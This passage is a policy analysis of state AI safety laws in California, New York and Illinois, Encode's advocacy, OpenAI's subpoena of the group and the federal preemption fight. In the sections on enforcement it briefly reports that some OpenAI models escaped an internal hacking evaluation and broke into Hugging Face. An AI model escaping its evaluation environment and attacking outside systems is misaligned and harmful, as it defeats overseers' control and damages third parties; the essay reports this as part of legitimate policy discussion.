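A sceptic can explain SB 53's passage without giving Encode much credit. The bill was weaker than SB 1047, and industry fought it more quietly, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers, according to Transformer. Legislators had also become more worried about AI after companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The governor's own experts had supplied the main recommendations.

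Revanur accepted much of this when Qureshi put a similar case to her in the interview. She said SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory" and credited the working group with its "core bones". But she also said the work on SB 1047 had a "delayed payoff", because it had got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier models, given Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office and practice in building a coalition, and drawn enough of Newsom's attention that he convened the working group. She thought one could even argue that SB 53 would not have passed as it did without SB 1047.

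Her best point is the link to the working group. Newsom set the group up in response to SB 1047, so the sceptic can't treat its report as an independent cause. SB 1047 also influenced at least one company, since Anthropic wrote that it supported SB 53 after considering the lessons of the earlier bill.

The evidence about the coalition is weaker. The September analysis lists more than 50 supporters, including the service workers' union SEIU and the iron workers, both of which had backed SB 1047. The list names Encode three times, under different versions of its name, but SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union whose members Encode had recruited in 2024, is not on it. The 37-0 vote proves little about whether legislators were ready for transparency rules, because the bill did not yet contain any.

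Interviews with legislators who opposed SB 1047 but voted for the final SB 53 would help settle whether the milder terms, the new models or the earlier debate changed their minds. Dated drafts from the governor's office and the working group would show how much each took from SB 1047. Other states offer a rougher test. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act by the time of the September analysis, which suggests that the political climate had changed beyond California. However, Revanur thinks the work in California made New York easier too.

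Even if she is right, the argument shows the value of SB 1047 rather than of Encode. Wiener and the other co-sponsors also worked on the bill, and any of them could claim credit for the same later benefits.

### The OpenAI subpoena

In August 2025, while the co-sponsors were still negotiating, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company also subpoenaed Encode. Formally, the subpoenas were part of a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

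The blogger thezvi reproduced the subpoena's nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Most concerned possible links with Musk or with Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI also wanted the names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates, and everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance. Another request covered all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", which would have included Calvin's private messages to legislators. Field (2025) wrote in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven nonprofits reported receiving subpoenas.

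Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with competitors. He called the subpoena routine and said lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

This could justify asking about Musk, though Encode says he has never funded it. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53 that didn't concern him. OpenAI was also trying to change the bill. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed up to the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Calvin thought this might exempt OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main duties.

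Encode found pro bono lawyers and refused to hand over any documents. Calvin spoke to the San Francisco Standard about the subpoena in September but did not publicise the request about SB 53 until 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman that he hadn't wanted the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting" (*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, 2025). He then accused OpenAI of intimidation in an X thread that Revanur says had 6 million views. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded that "this doesn't seem great".

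Revanur was much more conciliatory. She told The Decoder, for its article *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, that "we respect OpenAI and want its mission to succeed". In a statement on X, she called the company's concerns about collusion reasonable and said that OpenAI attracted disproportionate criticism. Qureshi told her that this looked like an attempt to appease OpenAI. Revanur answered that she had wanted to expose the incident without ruling out future cooperation, because Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists whenever it worked on a state bill.

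Encode spoke kindly of OpenAI but didn't give it any documents, so "appeasement" seems too strong. It is less clear whether the kindness worked. Revanur says relations have improved, and she sees OpenAI's later support for the Illinois bill as some vindication. But she also credits pressure from OpenAI's employees and the failure of the company's earlier political strategy. Calvin's public accusation may have helped as much as her restraint did.

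The dispute seems to have ended without a ruling on Encode's refusal. In late August, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from further discovery (demands for evidence) about Musk's offer to buy the company and Meta's possible role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Calvin told Goldman in October that OpenAI had not replied to Encode's refusal. Kwon wrote that month that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but "discovery is now closed, and that's that".

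### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. OES runs an online portal for incident reports and the summaries on internal deployment, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Because these filings are confidential, outsiders can't easily check whether companies make them. The first anonymised reports from OES and the Attorney General are due by 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

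The hearing was about the law's first big test. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an internal evaluation of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OES official said at the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED explained that the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

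The September amendments probably determined whether the incident had to be reported. In the July 2025 version, a developer had to report a loss of control that damaged property, and the exclusion for evaluations applied only to deceptive behaviour by a model, so a break-in at another company would have had a much better chance of qualifying. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and Calvin said that it would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger law.

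Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office has also been hiring AI specialists for an oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

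In November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) called SB 53 "a critical first step" in *Trust but Verify*, but wrote that California still had to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their co-author Cuéllar had co-led the working group and has since joined Anthropic. Early in the year, Wiener had predicted that audits could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*). By the start of December, Bonta and a state senator were proposing a stricter bill that would slow AI development with "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

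## New York, Illinois and the defence of state laws against Congress

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's Assembly was still working on SB 53. Its lead legislators, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had written a bill closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

### New York's bill and Governor Hochul's rewrite

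The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required them to publish a safety framework and keep test records, much as SB 1047 would have. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

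Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. An incident could be a model acting without a user's request, the theft of its weights or the failure of important controls, provided the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill. Early that month she sent back a version with the original text crossed out and replaced by wording almost identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen it and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). The talks then seemed to stall. Hochul treated the rewrite as her best offer, and legislators could not accept weakening the bill so much, according to City & State New York (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025).

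They reached a compromise, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it through a later bill, called a chapter amendment. Hochul signed this one, S.8828, on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. It replaced the entire original text with a new one, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

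The legislators had won back several provisions that SB 53 lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, whereas SB 53 gives them 15 days. They must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. They also pay for a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and repeat violations can cost them $3 million. Gounardes told City & State New York that the RAISE Act was "the strongest law in the country".

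The losses were larger. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was removed, and the maximum fines fell by 90%. The main duties now apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The old test, based on computing costs, would also have covered well-funded companies with little revenue.

The 72-hour deadline also applies to fewer incidents than it might seem, because New York adopted California's narrow definition of an incident. The original bill would have taken effect 90 days after signing, so it would have been in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and would probably have required a report. The amended law was not yet in force, and probably would not have required one anyway.

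It is hard to tell what Encode contributed. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that "our job was easier in New York" because of the work in California, but she did not say what Encode did there. In their statement on the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores attacked technology lobbyists but did not name Encode or any other outside supporter. New York has no equivalent of California's co-sponsors, so Encode's role is not formally listed either.

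### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois moved much faster. SB 315 had been idle for a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments to it on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Republicans in both houses co-sponsored it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI had opposed similar efforts before, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and now described the bill as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the country. Revanur said that Encode's job had been easier in Illinois too, but again did not say what Encode had done there.

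The new requirement in Illinois is a yearly third-party audit, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not license or approve auditors for the work.

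The developer must then give the auditor all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security information. The first draft of the RAISE Act, posted on the New York State Senate's website, would have let New York's Attorney General read the whole report on request.

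The audit covers the developer's compliance with its duties, mainly the duty to follow its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The audit still fills a gap in California's law, which gives the state no routine way to find out that a developer has broken its own framework. In Illinois, an outside auditor will check compliance every year, and the public will see at least part of the findings.

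A developer that skips the audit, fails to report an incident or breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. As in California, the first fine is small for a company of this size, so an embarrassing audit report may deter it more.

### Does each state law make a stronger one easier?

Qureshi asked Revanur whether a weak SB 53 might set a low standard for everyone else. Revanur replied that Illinois had just passed the audit requirement that California dropped. She believes in a "second-mover advantage": once one governor has taken credit for an AI law and one legislature has withstood the lobbying, other states feel safer doing the same and can go further.

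Illinois was the first state to enact an audit requirement, though earlier bills in California and New York had included one. SB 1047 contained it, but Newsom vetoed the bill. The RAISE Act contained it when Bores introduced the bill in March 2025, but the version that the legislature passed in June did not. Amendments added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it in September. New York's amended law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks.

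The Illinois audit clause closely follows the one that New York discarded. Both require a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", and the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Illinois therefore took the audit from drafts that had not become law, which supports Revanur's view that failed bills can be useful later. Most of the rest came from enacted laws, with the definitions taken from California and the 72-hour deadline, the larger fines for repeat violations and the fees on developers from New York. Illinois did not always choose the stricter wording. Its developers must describe how they "approach" risks, as in California, and it left out New York's "in detail".

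| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers pay for enforcement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
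| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

On the table alone, Revanur is mostly right, since each law is stricter than the one before it in some important way. But New York's legislature had passed a much stronger bill before SB 53 became law. SB 53 then gave Hochul a ready-made replacement, already signed by the Democratic governor of a state with many AI companies. *The new frontier*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". Bores instead said that New York had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling". New York's final text does go slightly further than SB 53, but SB 53 also helped to weaken the bill that New York's legislature had first passed.

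An existing law seems to make it easier to pass a similar one with an addition or two, and harder to pass a very different one. This fits Illinois, where legislators added audits to a text that companies already knew. OpenAI's support probably mattered too, and Revanur herself said that people had become more worried about unreleased models since Anthropic's Mythos. It isn't possible to tell from the speed of the Illinois vote how much each of these contributed.

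The model shared by the three laws has won some support outside the usual coalition. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the laws and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

New York may soon go further than that starting point. At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, whatever their revenue, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These developers would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated. The state could limit the computing power they use for training or automated research when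 necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to restrict a model's release in New York.

The bill would also require assessments by state-licensed independent examiners, which Illinois's law does not. Ben Snyder, Encode's director of state policy, told StateScoop that this was one of the bill's most important parts. He wanted experts who could judge companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them", and noted that outside researchers had only a few days and limited access when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would restore much of what Hochul removed in 2025. If she signs it in a similar form, Revanur's claim will look much stronger.

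### The fight over federal preemption

Congress could override all of these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Encode worked on the coalition against it, which involved more than 150 organisations and five open letters. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that some of the groups would not have found each other without active coordination, and that her colleague Adam Billen leads monthly calls for hundreds of allies. Her account is plausible, but the coalition was not the only cause of the vote, since many Republican governors and state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium.

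President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warned that some state laws might still be challenged under it. Preemption proposals returned to the House in 2026, including the FRONTIER Act. Revanur called the renewed fight Encode's "third preemption rodeo". That November the United States still had no federal AI policy to replace the state laws, and New York was preparing to enforce its own law.

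Encode does not object to a federal law as such. Revanur argues that state laws give Encode and its allies bargaining power. If no state had acted, she says, Congress could have passed a weak or voluntary framework and presented it as progress. Now the groups that oppose preemption can refuse any deal that offers less than California, New York and Illinois already have. She wants more than those states have, including a well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

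The Illinois law includes a version of this bargain. A developer can comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. New York's similar clause covers only incident reporting and doesn't mention audits.

The argument's weakness is that Congress can override all three laws with one weaker than any of them. Encode's bargaining power therefore comes from its coalition's ability to block a bill, and the state laws only help define what the coalition will accept. These laws may also give companies more reason to want preemption. Some people had already suggested SB 53 as a national standard by December 2025, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois could no longer require audits.

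The usual case for preemption is that developers should not have to follow a different set of rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, calls these differing state rules an "emerging patchwork". Engine, which speaks for start-ups, said that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build on them.

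The patchwork objection is weak against the three laws as they stand. They use the same computing threshold, the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that New York had harmonised its rules with California's instead of adding to a patchwork. A company can comply in all three states by meeting the strictest version of each duty. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many will do so. The remaining burden is mostly extra paperwork, such as separate filings on internal deployment in each state, and it falls on companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

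The RAISE Act 2.0 would make the objection much stronger. If New York limited the computing power for a training run, customers in every state would get a different model, or get it later. It is reasonable to think Congress should decide on such a limit, even if one also thinks Congress has been too slow.

The industry has also put money into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns) funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It began attacking Bores the same week news of Hochul's rewrite came out. Revanur said in May 2026 that such groups looked "more and more like a paper tiger", because some of their targets had gained publicity and donations from the attacks. But her point applies only to elections, and the RAISE Act lost most of its force in private negotiations with Hochul.

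### Can the states enforce their laws?

Revanur sees capable state regulators as the "real win" in these laws, but that win is not yet secure. She told 80,000 Hours that the critical question in California and New York was now whether the offices would have experts and enough resources, and that Encode was trying to influence this as well.

New York's office had little time to prepare. It got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened a registration website for large developers on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The state also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems and train researchers (Slashdot,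 *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program*, 2026). The centre could eventually provide the expertise the office needs, but it will not provide much by January.

Funding should be less of a problem because New York and Illinois both divide the cost of running their laws among the large developers, so the offices do not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money. This partly addresses Dave Min's 2024 warning that a state could not attract good enough staff, although even a well-funded agency will struggle to match what AI companies pay.

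Security may be harder to fix. New York and Illinois will receive the same kind of confidential summaries on internal deployment as California, and Revanur admitted that states often lack the federal government's security practices. Both laws require officials to restrict access to these summaries and protect them from intruders, but neither sets a technical standard for doing so. A serious leak would harm the company concerned and give Congress a good reason to take this oversight away from the states.

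The lead legislators do not seem to think transparency is enough. On 3 September 2026, three of them called for a pact to pace the development of AI. The three state laws let officials fine a company for a missing document, a false statement or a broken promise, but not slow its work or stop a training run, however dangerous they think it is.
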